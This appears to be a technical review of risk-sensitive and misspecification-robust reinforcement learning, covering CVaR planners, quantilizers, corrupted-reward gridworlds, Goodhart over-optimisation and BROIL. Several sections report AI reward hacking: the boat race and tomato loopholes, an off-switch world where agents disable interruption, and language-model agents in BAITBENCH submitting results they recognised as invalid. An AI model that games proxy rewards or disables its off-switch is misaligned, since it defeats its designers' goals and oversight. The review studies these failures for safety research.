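Rigter and colleagues used two environments where the agent doesn't know the probabilities at the start. Each episode draws them from a known prior distribution, and the agent updates its beliefs as it plays. A bad return can therefore come from bad luck, an unfavourable draw of the probabilities, or both.

In the Betting Game, adapted from earlier work on CVaR, the agent starts with 10 units of money and has six chances to bet 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 units, if it has enough. It wins or loses the amount it bets, and the return is the money left at the end. Each episode's chance of winning is drawn from a beta distribution with parameters 10/11 and 1/11. The average chance is 10/11, but in about 7% of episodes it is below one half.

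In the Autonomous Vehicle domain, a car drives across a road network and receives 80 points on arrival, minus its travel time. Each stretch of road can be fast, medium or slow. A highway takes 1, 2 or 18 units of time, a main road 2, 4 or 13, a street 4, 5 or 11, and a lane 7, 7 or 8. Under the prior, each stretch has a one-in-six chance of being slow, and fast and medium are equally likely. Highways average 4.25 units and lanes 7.17, with main roads and streets in between, so the roads with the best average times have the worst slow times.

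Rigter and colleagues ran three versions of a tree-search planner, which simulates possible futures before each move. One maximised the average return, and the other two maximised static CVaR at α = 0.2 and α = 0.03. The table gives their scores over 2,000 episodes.

| Environment | Objective | Average return | CVaR at α = 0.2 | CVaR at α = 0.03 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Betting Game | Average | 59.4 | 17.1 | 0.0 |
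| Betting Game | CVaR, α = 0.2 | 46.8 | 20.1 | 0.0 |
| Betting Game | CVaR, α = 0.03 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Autonomous Vehicle | Average | 50.2 | 21.5 | 5.6 |
| Autonomous Vehicle | CVaR, α = 0.2 | 38.3 | 27.8 | 18.9 |
| Autonomous Vehicle | CVaR, α = 0.03 | 29.6 | 25.4 | 23.5 |

Each planner does best on the measure it optimises. This is clear for all three planners in the Autonomous Vehicle domain. In the Betting Game, the evidence is weaker for the α = 0.2 planner, which leads on its own measure by only about two standard errors.

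The α = 0.03 planner in the Betting Game almost never bets, which is the right policy for its objective. The first bet loses in 1/11 of episodes (about 9%), which exceeds α, so every episode in the tail starts with a loss. After one loss, the estimated chance of winning also falls to 5/11, which makes further bets unattractive. An agent that keeps its 10 units has a return of 10 in every episode, and no policy has a higher CVaR at that level. This result completely separates the planner from the average maximiser, but an agent that had learned nothing and always bet 0 would get the same score.

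The α = 0.2 planner still ends with nothing in the worst 3% of episodes. Its objective averages over the worst 20%, so gains in the better episodes within that tail can make up for complete losses in the worst ones. A risk-averse CVaR agent can therefore still accept ruin if ruin is rare compared with its α.

### Five environments in a tree-search study

In October 2026, Trinh and colleagues reused the Guarded Maze, the Betting Game and the Autonomous Vehicle domain with different rules, and added two other environments. They compared scalar planners (UCT, MaxUCT and PowerUCT), which store a single value for each action, with distributional planners (CATSO and PATSO), which store an estimated distribution of returns for each action and choose by its CVaR. CATSO represents the distribution with a grid of possible returns, while PATSO uses a set of weighted points that adapts to the observed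 returns.

In the first new environment, Two-level Risky Treasure, the agent chooses between a safe reward of 2 and a gamble that yields 500 with probability 0.4 and −10 otherwise. An agent that enters the risky branch sees a noisy hint and can still withdraw, with a penalty of 1. The second, Risky Shortcut Gridworld, has a short route beside a cliff and a longer safe route. The agent loses 1 for each step and 20 for a fall, and gains 5 for reaching the goal. In certain cells, wind carries the agent over the edge 2% of the time.

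The study has 50 training seeds, with 200 evaluation runs for each. The table shows static CVaR and the average number of catastrophes per 200 runs, with a range where the three scalar planners differ.

| Environment | α | CVaR, scalar planners | CVaR, CATSO | CVaR, PATSO | Catastrophes, scalar planners | Catastrophes, CATSO | Catastrophes, PATSO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
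| Risky Treasure | 0.25 | −10.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 119.8 to 120.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Autonomous Vehicle | 0.05 | −31.7 to −31.6 | −31.4 | −28.2 | 2.8 to 3.4 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Risky Shortcut | 0.05 | −14.6 to −13.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.7 to 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Betting Game | 0.25 | −16.0 | −5.6 | −13.7 | 21.1 to 23.1 | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| Guarded Maze | 0.25 | −0.14 to −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.04 | 60.0 to 61.7 | 1.3 | 0 |

PATSO has a better tail than every scalar planner in all five environments, and no catastrophes in four of them. CATSO does much better than the scalar planners in four environments, but about the same as them in the Autonomous Vehicle domain.

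The new costs in that domain may explain why, since the largest is no longer rare. Trinh and colleagues give the three outcomes on each road probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4.

| Road | Times in Rigter and colleagues | Average | Costs in Trinh and colleagues | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highway | 1, 2, 18 | 4.25 | 1, 2, 10 | 4.8 |
| Main road | 2, 4, 13 | 4.67 | 3, 4, 7 | 4.8 |
| Street | 4, 5, 11 | 5.58 | 2, 3, 5 | 3.4 |
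| Lane | 7, 7, 8 | 7.17 | 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 |

With the printed costs, highways have the worst tail and also some of the highest average costs, so neither kind of agent has a reason to use them. The catastrophe counts support this, since the scalar planners recorded about three, while a planner that used one stretch of highway on every trip would meet that stretch's largest cost in about 80 of 200 runs.

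The remaining conflict is between streets, which have the lowest average cost, and lanes, whose cost is fixed. Seven stretches of street cost 23.8 on average and about 31.1 in the worst 5% of trips, while seven stretches of lane always cost 28. The scalar planners' scores are close to the street figures and PATSO's are close to the lane figure, so the domain probably separates the two objectives, but by much less than the description of risky highways suggests.

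The Guarded Maze also changed. The guard now pays or charges the agent one of five amounts, from −60 to 60, centred on zero. If the distribution is symmetric, the average toll is zero, and an average maximiser takes the shortcut however short the detour is. Bad guard outcomes occurred in about 31% of the scalar planners' runs, which is more than α = 0.25, so the tail contains only tolls of 30 or 60. An episode lasts at most 20 steps, so any detour the agent can complete costs less than that. The new version therefore meets the separation condition easily, but its losses are far from rare. (The published CVaR scores are presumably rescaled, since a single step costs a full point.)

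Risky Treasure clearly separates risk-neutral agents from CVaR agents. If the hint is ignored, the gamble returns 194 on average, but a CVaR agent takes a guaranteed 2 instead at any α below about 0.61. Because the gamble fails 60% of the time, the environment tests whether an agent accounts for its worst returns at all, but shows little about how it handles rare catastrophes.

Risky Shortcut is closer to the original idea. The scalar planners fell in about 4% of runs. Suppose that is the risk of the short route, and a fall loses about 25 points, including the missed goal reward. Risk-neutral and risk-sensitive agents would then choose different routes if the safe route scored between 1 and 20 points less than the short route does without a fall. Two extra steps on the safe route would be enough to create this difference.

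In the new Betting Game, the agent can bet any multiple of one-eighth of its money in each of six rounds, and losing everything counts as a catastrophe. CATSO's CVaR is far better than PATSO's, but it varies widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 5.6. The scalar planners went bankrupt in about 22 of 200 runs, but the worst quarter is 50 runs, so the number of bankruptcies doesn't describe the whole tail. A planner could also reduce that number by keeping a tiny amount of money.

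Trinh and colleagues designed CATSO and PATSO to maximise nested CVaR but scored them on static CVaR. The mismatch probably matters little for a simple shortcut. If the shortcut has two separate 2% chances of a fall and α = 0.05, the effective probability of a fall is 79% under static CVaR and 64% under nested CVaR, so a short detour is better under both. The choice of α is more of a problem, because Trinh and colleagues tuned it separately for each environment from four values.

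Trinh and colleagues conclude that storing distributions helps a planner improve its tail returns. The planners that store distributions did have much better tail returns than the scalar planners in these environments, but the scalar planners never tried to maximise CVaR, so the difference could come entirely from their objective. The paper also reports that the scalar planners remain competitive on average return, but its full results table omits that measure. With α = 1, CATSO and PATSO maximise average return while still storing distributions. Running them at that setting, and reporting average returns as well, would separate the effect of the objective from the effect of the stored distribution.

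## The misspecification view: testing agents against a reward that is wrong

A CVaR agent learns about catastrophes from its own returns, and a constrained agent learns about hazards from the cost signal. Alignment researchers worry about failures that appear in neither the returns nor the cost signal, where an agent earns a high proxy reward but a low true reward. A test for such failures therefore has to score agents on the true reward.

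The standard example comes from 2016, when Amodei and Clark trained an agent on a boat racing game. The agent circled in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and lost every race. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) report in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that circling scored only about 20% more than a winning strategy. They distinguish this kind of error from noise. An agent can average out noise by collecting more data, but the lagoon gives the same inflated score on every visit.

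### AI Safety Gridworlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds*, the 2017 DeepMind suite that includes the box-pushing task, consists of grids of at most 10 by 10 cells. In most environments the agent loses 1 point per step, gains 50 for reaching a goal and has at most 100 steps. An environment is a specification problem if its hidden performance function differs from the visible reward. If the two are identical, it is a robustness problem, and the difficulty has another source, such as a test environment that differs from the training environment.

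The paper recommends risk-sensitive methods mainly for robustness problems. In its lava world, the agent learns to cross a bridge that is shifted by one cell during testing, and one suggested solution is a policy that stays as far from the lava as possible. For specification problems, the paper discusses risk aversion only with respect to uncertainty about the reward itself.

Randomness plays a different role in each of three specification worlds:

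- **Boat race.** The agent earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile clockwise, while the hidden score counts progress around the track. Stepping back and forth on one arrow tile earns as much as driving round, 50 points over 100 steps. Nothing is random, so an agent that uses the loophole fails in every episode.
- **Tomato watering.** Each tomato has a 3% chance of drying out at every step, and the agent earns reward for tomatoes that look watered. Standing in a bucket makes them all look watered. The drying is random, but the error in the reward is systematic. The bucket also hides the fluctuations, so it improves both the average and the tail of the proxy.
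- **Off-switch.** A corridor cell interrupts the agent half the time and holds it there until the episode ends. The agent can disable this by taking a longer route past a button. Interruption is random, but the designers don't count it as a failure, and they want the agent to leave the button alone.

The off-switch world offers a shortcut and a detour, and the shortcut carries a 50% chance of losing more than 100 points. An agent that maximises average return already has good reason to make the unsafe choice and press the button. A CVaR agent has even more reason to press it, because it is more averse to bad outcomes.

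The boat race has a weakness as a test. Both ways of driving earn the same visible reward, so an agent may drive properly only because it has not found the loophole.

In the 2017 experiments, two standard deep learning agents learned to earn the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden scores of the specification worlds. The paper attributes this to their lack of any mechanism for dealing with such problems. It acknowledges that scoring an agent on something it can't observe may seem unfair, but argues that real tasks are likely to have the same problem.

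In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the same grids to text and ran four language models on them. The prompts listed the available actions but didn't explain the goal or the rewards. In the absent supervisor world, a shortcut crosses a tile with a penalty of 30. A supervisor is present half the time, and the visible reward includes the penalty only then, while the hidden score always includes it. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden score.

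Çağatan and Zhao treat such gaps as specification gaming, but this one has a simpler explanation. They report that the models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. If the trip is worth about 43 points before penalties, an agent that always crosses the tile scores about 43 − 15 = 28 on the visible reward and 43 − 30 = 13 on the hidden one. GPT-5-mini's scores fit this almost exactly, so they are not evidence that it exploited the supervisor's absence.

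A good hidden score can also be misleading. Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 41.3 on the hidden score of the off-switch world, which is about the maximum, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption cell for an item to collect.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the visible reward. This widened the gap between visible and hidden reward, and prompts that encouraged exploration didn't fix it. These results are better evidence of a problem with the proxy, since the models had optimised it.

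### Quantilizers and their bound

An agent without access to the true reward can still limit how hard it optimises the proxy. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer to do this in 2015. It starts from a base distribution D of actions that the designer trusts, such as the actions people usually take. A q-quantilizer ranks these actions by proxy reward and samples from the top fraction q in proportion to their probabilities under D. It imitates D when q = 1 and gets closer to always picking the highest-ranked action in D as q approaches 0.

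The guarantee concerns harm that the proxy leaves out. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the formal version, which takes two steps:

1. The quantilizer never picks an action below the top fraction. The actions inside it have a total probability of q under D, so dividing each probability by q makes them sum to 1. An action on the boundary gets only what is left over. If Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of choosing action a, then Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action.
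2. Let h(a) ≥ 0 be the harm from action a. The quantilizer's expected harm is Σ Q(a)h(a), which is at most (1/q) Σ D(a)h(a). This is 1/q times the expected harm of the base distribution.

Suppose D contains 1,000 equally likely plans. One exploits an error in the proxy, so it ranks first, and it causes 500 units of harm. The others are harmless. Picking a plan at random from D has an expected harm of 0.5. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 100 plans, so it chooses the harmful one 1% of the time, for an expected harm of 5. A 0.01-quantilizer has an expected harm of 50, and a maximiser causes 500 every time.

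The quantilizers exactly reach the limit because all the harm is at the top of the ranking. If the harmful plan ranked 500th, neither quantilizer would ever choose it. The factor 1/q resembles the 1/α in CVaR, but it limits the agent's own choices rather than those of an imagined adversary. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, adds that quantilizing is optimal among strategies whose harm is limited in this way.

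The derivation holds only if harm is non-negative. Suppose half the plans have a hidden benefit of 100 and half have a hidden harm of 100. The average hidden effect under the base distribution is then zero, but the top tenth of plans by proxy reward could all be harmful. Carey shows that a quantilizer has no performance guarantee if the hidden part of the reward can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad.

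Repeated decisions also weaken the bound. An agent that quantilizes each step separately can make a particular sequence of T actions up to 1/q^T times as likely as it was under D. With q = 0.1, that is a factor of 1,000 after three steps. Quantilizing over whole policies avoids this, but requires a trusted distribution over policies.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) ask where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its average error. They also worry that lowering q will seem to improve performance while increasing the risk, possibly until a sudden failure. This second problem seems to be the main practical difficulty, because a designer who sees only the proxy has an incentive to keep lowering q.

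Carey tested the method in three simulated tasks with separate proxy and true rewards. In one, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, while the true reward was for staying up and moving forward. The reinforcement learning agents earned high proxy reward and low true reward in all three tasks, and the quantilizers beat them on true reward. Compared with the baseline of imitating all the demonstrations, a quantilizer did substantially better in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore too strong.

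### The corrupted-reward gridworld

Everitt and colleagues tested a related agent in 2017. Their grid has 25 tiles. One is corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles have a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles have 0.1. Walking into a wall earns no reward. The agent can stay on a tile indefinitely, and the grid never resets.

They compared three kinds of agent. Q-learning estimates the value of each action and takes the one with the highest estimate, except 10% of the time, when it acts randomly. Softmax Q-learning takes actions with higher estimated values more often. The quantilising agent explores every tile, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Its δ is a reward threshold, unlike the fraction q of a standard quantilizer.

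The table gives the average reward per step after a million steps, with the standard deviation over 100 runs.

| Goal tiles | Agent | Observed reward | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Q-learning | 0.923 ± 0.000 | 0.009 ± 0.000 |
| 1 | Softmax Q-learning | 0.671 ± 0.001 | 0.035 ± 0.000 |
| 1 | Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.838 ± 0.15 | 0.378 ± 0.35 |
| 1 | Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.943 ± 0.12 | 0.133 ± 0.27 |
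| 1 | Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.979 ± 0.08 | 0.049 ± 0.18 |
| 2 | Q-learning | 0.921 ± 0.001 | 0.031 ± 0.005 |
| 2 | Softmax Q-learning | 0.671 ± 0.000 | 0.074 ± 0.001 |
| 2 | Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.934 ± 0.05 | 0.594 ± 0.43 |
| 2 | Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.931 ± 0.05 | 0.621 ± 0.42 |
| 2 | Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.944 ± 0.05 | 0.504 ± 0.45 |
| 4 | Q-learning | 0.924 ± 0.000 | 0.009 ± 0.000 |
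| 4 | Softmax Q-learning | 0.657 ± 0.000 | 0.111 ± 0.001 |
| 4 | Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.918 ± 0.04 | 0.738 ± 0.35 |
| 4 | Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.926 ± 0.04 | 0.666 ± 0.39 |
| 4 | Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.915 ± 0.04 | 0.765 ± 0.32 |

Q-learning spends nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. With two or four goal tiles, the quantilising agent observes about the same reward as Q-learning but earns far more true reward.

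The agent's standard deviations are large because it commits to one tile in each run. With four goal tiles and one corrupt tile, it should pick a goal tile in four runs out of five, giving an average true reward of 0.72 and a standard deviation of 0.36, close to the measured values. In the other fifth of runs it earns almost nothing, as Q-learning does, which matters to a designer who will deploy only one agent.

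The results with one goal tile are harder to explain. All three thresholds lie between an empty tile's 0.1 and a goal tile's 0.9, so under each one the agent should choose between the same two tiles and earn an average true reward of about 0.45. But at δ = 0.8 it earned only 0.049. The difference presumably comes from how the agent learned or estimated its rewards, since the rule as stated doesn't predict it.

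Everitt and colleagues also prove a bound on how much true reward the quantilising agent loses. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, the long-run loss is at most about 0.06 per step, on a scale where the maximum reward is 1. The proof assumes that good states are plentiful. For example, at least half must have a true reward of 0.5 or more. At most 4 of the 25 tiles in the experiment do, so the bound doesn't apply to that experiment.

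Some assumption of this kind is necessary. For any world with a true reward r in each state, there is another with a true reward of 1 − r and a different pattern of corruption, such that the agent observes exactly the same rewards in both. Any behaviour that does well in one does badly in the other, and the agent cannot learn from experience which world it is in. Everitt and colleagues conclude that if every kind of corruption is possible, every agent's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst agent.

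### Measuring over-optimisation

The corrupted-reward experiment reports each agent's final results, but over-optimisation occurs during optimisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an operational test for it: the average proxy reward rises and the average true reward falls from one optimisation step to the next. An evaluator therefore has to record both rewards at several stages.

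Wahi notes that this test misses some cases of reward hacking. In one production system, a change to a prompt raised an automated judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same. Although the apparent improvement was false, this doesn't count as over-optimisation because the true measure never fell.

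Karwowski, Bai and colleagues measured how often over-optimisation occurs in small artificial environments in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They used grids, cliff worlds where a move beside the edge can lead to a fall, branching trees, and processes with random transition probabilities. For each environment, they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and mixed in increasing amounts of the other to produce ten proxies.

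They then computed policies for each proxy at many levels of optimisation pressure. Pressure here means how strongly a policy favours high-value actions over random ones, not how long it trains. They rescaled the rewards so that the worst policy had an average return of 0 and the best had 1. The drop in true return is its highest value at any pressure minus its value at full pressure. If true return peaks at 0.8 and ends at 0.6, the drop is 0.2.

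A drop occurred in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, which shows that over-optimisation can happen without a loophole deliberately built into the reward. The percentage counts drops of any size and depends on how Karwowski and colleagues generated the rewards, so it doesn't estimate how often a carefully designed reward would fail.

The explanation is geometric. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The possible sets of frequencies form a many-sided solid, and each reward function corresponds to a direction through it. If the proxy and true directions are less than 90 degrees apart, moving along the proxy direction increases both rewards at first. Once the policy reaches a face of the solid, it has to move along that face, and the best direction for the proxy may then reduce the true reward. This is more likely when the proxy and true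 directions are further apart.

The geometry also gives a rule for stopping early. If the designer knows the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward, the algorithm can stop before any true reward within that angle starts to fall. Stopping early prevented every drop in the experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the designer underestimates the angle, the guarantee fails. All the policies were trained on average return, so the experiment would have to be repeated with a CVaR objective to show whether risk aversion changes the 19.3%.

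### Planted shortcuts in 2026

More recent tests often use agents that write code or train models, tasks for which nobody can write down the full true reward. Researchers can instead plant a shortcut and check whether the agent uses it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a general way to do this. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies the idea to 89 command-line tasks, with shortcuts such as a copy of the solution in a hidden location. Every detection is a real use of a planted shortcut, but agents can also cheat in other ways, so the measured rates are lower bounds on cheating.

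*BAITBENCH* (2026) plants shortcuts in artificial machine-learning tasks. Across seven frontier agents, 57.1% of runs counted as reward hacking, and prompts that stressed valid results lowered this rate by only 6.2 percentage points. The agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid, so in those runs they apparently understood what the designer wanted and pursued the score anyway. A gridworld agent that sees only numbers can't do this. Because the tasks are designed to tempt agents, the rate in ordinary work may be quite different.

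Rewards can also be wrong by accident. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes a system trained by reinforcement learning, reports 305 fixes merged across 114 environment repositories during a single training run. One public coding environment exposed the correct fix in its version history, and another returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback. An agent can exploit leaks like these every time it encounters them, so the failure doesn't depend on chance.

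### When is poor performance catastrophic?

A low true reward may mean that the agent achieved little or that it did serious damage. Everitt and colleagues measure the shortfall from the best possible policy, a measure that doesn't distinguish these cases. In November 2026, Marklund and colleagues proposed a definition of catastrophic performance that uses two other reference points.

The baseline value V₀ is the expected true return if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value V⊥ is the expected true return of a trajectory that has nothing to do with what the designer wants. Formally, this trajectory comes from the distribution with the shortest description, and it is independent of the true reward. For a number η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if:

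V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V₀

At η = 0 the agent is no better than having no agent. At η = 1 it has undone all the benefits that the baseline offers over an unrelated trajectory. Marklund and colleagues set η = 1 at this point instead of at the worst possible outcome because they are concerned with agents that pursue the wrong goal, which should do less damage than equally capable agents that are trying to cause harm.

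One worked example uses a 48 by 48 grid with one place to seek and one to avoid, both unknown in advance. People have already moved the state close to the good place and continue to improve it. The baseline value is about 7.8, with 4.1 from the starting position and 3.7 from further improvement. The orthogonal value is 0, because an unrelated trajectory is as likely to be near the bad place as the good one. An agent with an expected true return of 3.9 is therefore 0.5-catastrophic.

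Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in this grid would seem catastrophic. They give a more intuitive example from the building game Minecraft, in which a player has spent a long time constructing a city. A random arrangement of blocks would almost certainly contain no city, so the drop from V₀ to V⊥ means losing everything the player built. A random arrangement would also be very unlikely to contain a city that the player detests, which would be worse than having no city.

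With this definition, we can distinguish a disappointing agent from a destructive one. The hidden scores in *AI Safety Gridworlds* don't always allow this, because an agent that stands still can score lower than one that reaches the goal unsafely.

However, V is an average taken before deployment over everything the designer is uncertain about. Suppose a design in the 48 by 48 grid has a true return of 9 in 95% of cases and 0 in the other 5%. Its average is 8.55, which is above the baseline, so it doesn't count as catastrophic to any degree, even though one deployment in 20 returns 0. The CVaR of its true return at α = 0.05 is 0, the same as the orthogonal value.

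## The reward-uncertainty view: risk aversion over what the reward might be

A designer needs a distribution over possible true rewards to calculate the CVaR of the true return. An agent with this distribution can be risk-averse about the reward itself when it chooses a policy, which makes CVaR a possible defence against misspecification.

In the tail-risk environments, the reward function was fixed and returns varied by chance. Here the agent is unsure of the reward function and has a probability for each candidate. It computes the policy's expected return under each one, which averages out the chance variation. CVaR at level α is the average of these expected returns over the worst fraction α of the probability mass. Benyamine and colleagues do the same for unknown transition probabilities.

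This gives a modest guarantee. The policy's expected return is at least the CVaR under every candidate with a probability of at least α. A policy with an acceptable CVaR at α = 0.05 is therefore acceptable under every candidate with a probability of 5% or more.

### BROIL

*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) introduces BROIL, a method built on this idea. In imitation learning, an agent sees demonstrations of a task but no reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from the demonstrations, but many different rewards usually fit them. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning keeps all these candidates and weights each by how well it explains the demonstrator's choices. It assumes that the demonstrator takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q is the action's value under the candidate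 reward and a larger β means the demonstrator makes fewer mistakes. The result is a posterior distribution over rewards, usually represented by a few thousand samples.

If ρ(π, R) is the expected return of policy π under reward R, BROIL solves:

maximise λ E[ρ(π, R)] + (1 − λ) CVaR_α[ρ(π, R)]

Both terms are computed over the posterior. At λ = 1 the agent is risk-neutral about the reward, and at λ = 0 it considers only the tail. Another version replaces ρ(π, R) with the policy's return minus the demonstrator's return under the same candidate reward, so the agent tries not to do much worse than the demonstrator under any plausible reward.

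The distribution over rewards can come from demonstrations, earlier tasks, or inverse reward design, a 2017 method that treats a hand-written proxy reward as evidence about the true reward. Inverse reward design is the closest of these to the misspecification problem, because the agent starts with a proxy and reasons about how that proxy might be wrong.

The calculation is fast for small problems. A policy's expected return under any one reward is a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each state, so the problem is a linear program. Brown and colleagues solved a grid of 3,600 states in about two minutes on a laptop. They note that an earlier method for CVaR over luck took two hours on a grid of similar size.

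### Three candidate rewards

Suppose a robot can reach its goal in 10 steps by road or in 4 steps across unfamiliar terrain, and it loses 1 point per step. The robot has three candidate rewards, which differ only in the extra penalty for crossing the terrain: 0, 2 or 80 points.

| Candidate reward | Probability | Return by road | Return across terrain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terrain is harmless | 0.70 | −10 | −4 |
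| Terrain is slightly costly | 0.25 | −10 | −6 |
| Terrain is very costly | 0.05 | −10 | −84 |
| Mean | | −10 | −8.5 |
| CVaR at α = 0.1 | | −10 | −45 |
| Worst case | | −10 | −84 |

The risk-neutral robot crosses the terrain because its expected return there is −8.5, compared with −10 on the road. At α = 0.1, the tail consists of the whole candidate under which crossing returns −84 and an equal probability mass from the candidate under which it returns −6. The CVaR of crossing is therefore (−84 − 6)/2 = −45, so the CVaR robot takes the road. With the mixed objective, the robot crosses only if λ is above about 0.96.

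A worst-case robot, which plans for the least favourable candidate, also takes the road. But if the very costly candidate has a probability of only 0.001 and the harmless one has the rest, the CVaR of crossing is about −6.8, so the CVaR robot crosses while the worst-case robot still takes the road. The usual argument for CVaR over the worst case is that an agent that gives full weight to every far-fetched candidate may never do anything useful.

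This example is deterministic, so a given route has the same return in every episode, whichever reward is true. The protection therefore comes entirely from the list of candidate rewards.

That is also the main objection to the approach. If the robot's designer never thought of the candidate with the very large penalty, the worst remaining return across the terrain is −6, and the risk-neutral, CVaR and worst-case robots all cross. If the terrain's true penalty is 80, they lose 84 points on every trip. CVaR only reweights the candidates the designer listed, so a candidate with zero probability stays at zero however cautious the agent is.

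### What BROIL did in two small environments

Brown and colleagues first tested their agent on a machine that ages through four states. In each state the agent can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing has a low expected cost, but the cost distribution has a long tail that grows as the machine ages. The agent planned with 2,000 sampled rewards at α = 0.01. With λ = 1 it never replaced parts. With λ = 0 it sometimes replaced them in the second and third states and always did so in the fourth. Randomising between the two actions can be optimal here because it spreads the risk across candidate rewards that rank the actions differently.

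The other test was a grid of red and white cells with unknown costs. A single demonstration stayed on white cells and ended at the exit, but it didn't cover the top right of the grid, where the shortest way out crosses red. Brown and colleagues compared BROIL at α = 0.05 with two older methods:

- Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which is risk-neutral, produced a very random policy that sometimes cut through red cells and sometimes moved away from the exit.
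- Linear programming apprenticeship learning (LPAL), which plans for the worst case, always avoided red. But it also tried to match how often the demonstrator visited each colour, so it didn't always leave quickly.

BROIL with λ = 1 took the shortcut through red. The version that compares its performance with the demonstrator's avoided red when λ was small, but the plain version crossed one red cell even at λ = 0, where it optimized only CVaR. Many of the candidate rewards that penalized red also penalized white, so a long walk on white was risky too. An agent that is risk-averse over rewards can therefore still enter unfamiliar cells, depending on how the penalties for different cells are correlated across the candidate rewards.

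BROIL had better average and tail returns than both baselines, but this is weak evidence because Brown and colleagues scored every method on the posterior that BROIL had optimised against, without choosing a true reward. BROIL was therefore almost certain to score best. The experiment shows that the optimisation works, but it doesn't test whether the posterior was accurate.

### The policy-gradient version

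A linear program needs a list of states and known transition probabilities. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, removed both requirements with a method called PG-BROIL. At each update, the algorithm:

1. runs the current policy and records a batch of episodes;
2. scores those same episodes under every candidate reward, which needs no further data from the environment;
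3. finds the candidates in the worst fraction α;
4. changes the policy to improve its return under all candidates, with a weight of λ + (1 − λ)/α on those in the tail and λ on the others.

With λ = 0.8 and α = 0.05, a candidate in the tail gets a weight of 4.8 and any other gets 0.8, so even with a fairly high λ, each tail candidate counts six times as much as one outside the tail.

The first experiments gave the agent a prior over rewards. In one, a simulated robot moves towards a goal with grey terrain in the way. Crossing the terrain has an average effect of +5 on the reward, but there is a 5% chance that the effect is −500. (The printed reward formula has the opposite sign, but the description and results fit this reading.) With a high λ the robot drove straight through, at λ = 0.45 it avoided some of the grey terrain, and with a low λ it went almost all the way around. At λ = 0 the policy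 was worse than at λ = 0.2 on both average return and CVaR. Javed and colleagues attribute this to unstable training when the agent learns from only a few candidate rewards at a time.

Later experiments are better tests of misspecification, because they score agents on outcomes the agents had to infer. In TrashBot, a robot should pick up trash in a white area and stay out of the grey area around it. It learned from three pairwise comparisons of demonstrations. In the Reacher task, an arm should touch a target. In the demonstrations, the arm never entered one region of the table. During testing, that region sometimes lay between the arm and the target.

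| Method | What it optimises | TrashBot: trash collected | TrashBot: steps in grey | Reacher: steps in uncertain region | Reacher: steps at target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioural cloning | Copies the demonstrated actions | 3.4 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 39.9 |
| GAIL | Imitation against an adversarial reward | 2.2 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| RAIL | GAIL with CVaR over luck | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
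| PBRL | The single most likely reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Bayesian REX | The mean reward of the posterior | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| PG-BROIL | Mean and CVaR over the posterior | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

The most useful comparison is with Bayesian REX, because PG-BROIL used the same posterior and only the objective differed. In Reacher, the candidate reward functions disagreed about whether the unseen region was good or bad, and their mean reward for it was slightly positive. The risk-neutral Bayesian REX agent therefore entered the region, while PG-BROIL mostly stayed out. Results varied a lot between episodes, and the two methods' times at the target were too close to show which spent longer there.

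In TrashBot, PG-BROIL collected more trash and took fewer risks. The demonstrations suggested that being in the white area might be rewarding in itself. The mean reward gave this about as much weight as picking up trash, so the risk-neutral agent could score well by staying there. But many individual candidate reward functions gave the white area a negative weight, so an agent that also had to do well under those had to collect trash.

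RAIL did badly in both tasks, but so did GAIL, which has no CVaR term. The imitation method could therefore be responsible for RAIL's poor results, so they don't show whether CVaR over luck helps with an uncertain reward.

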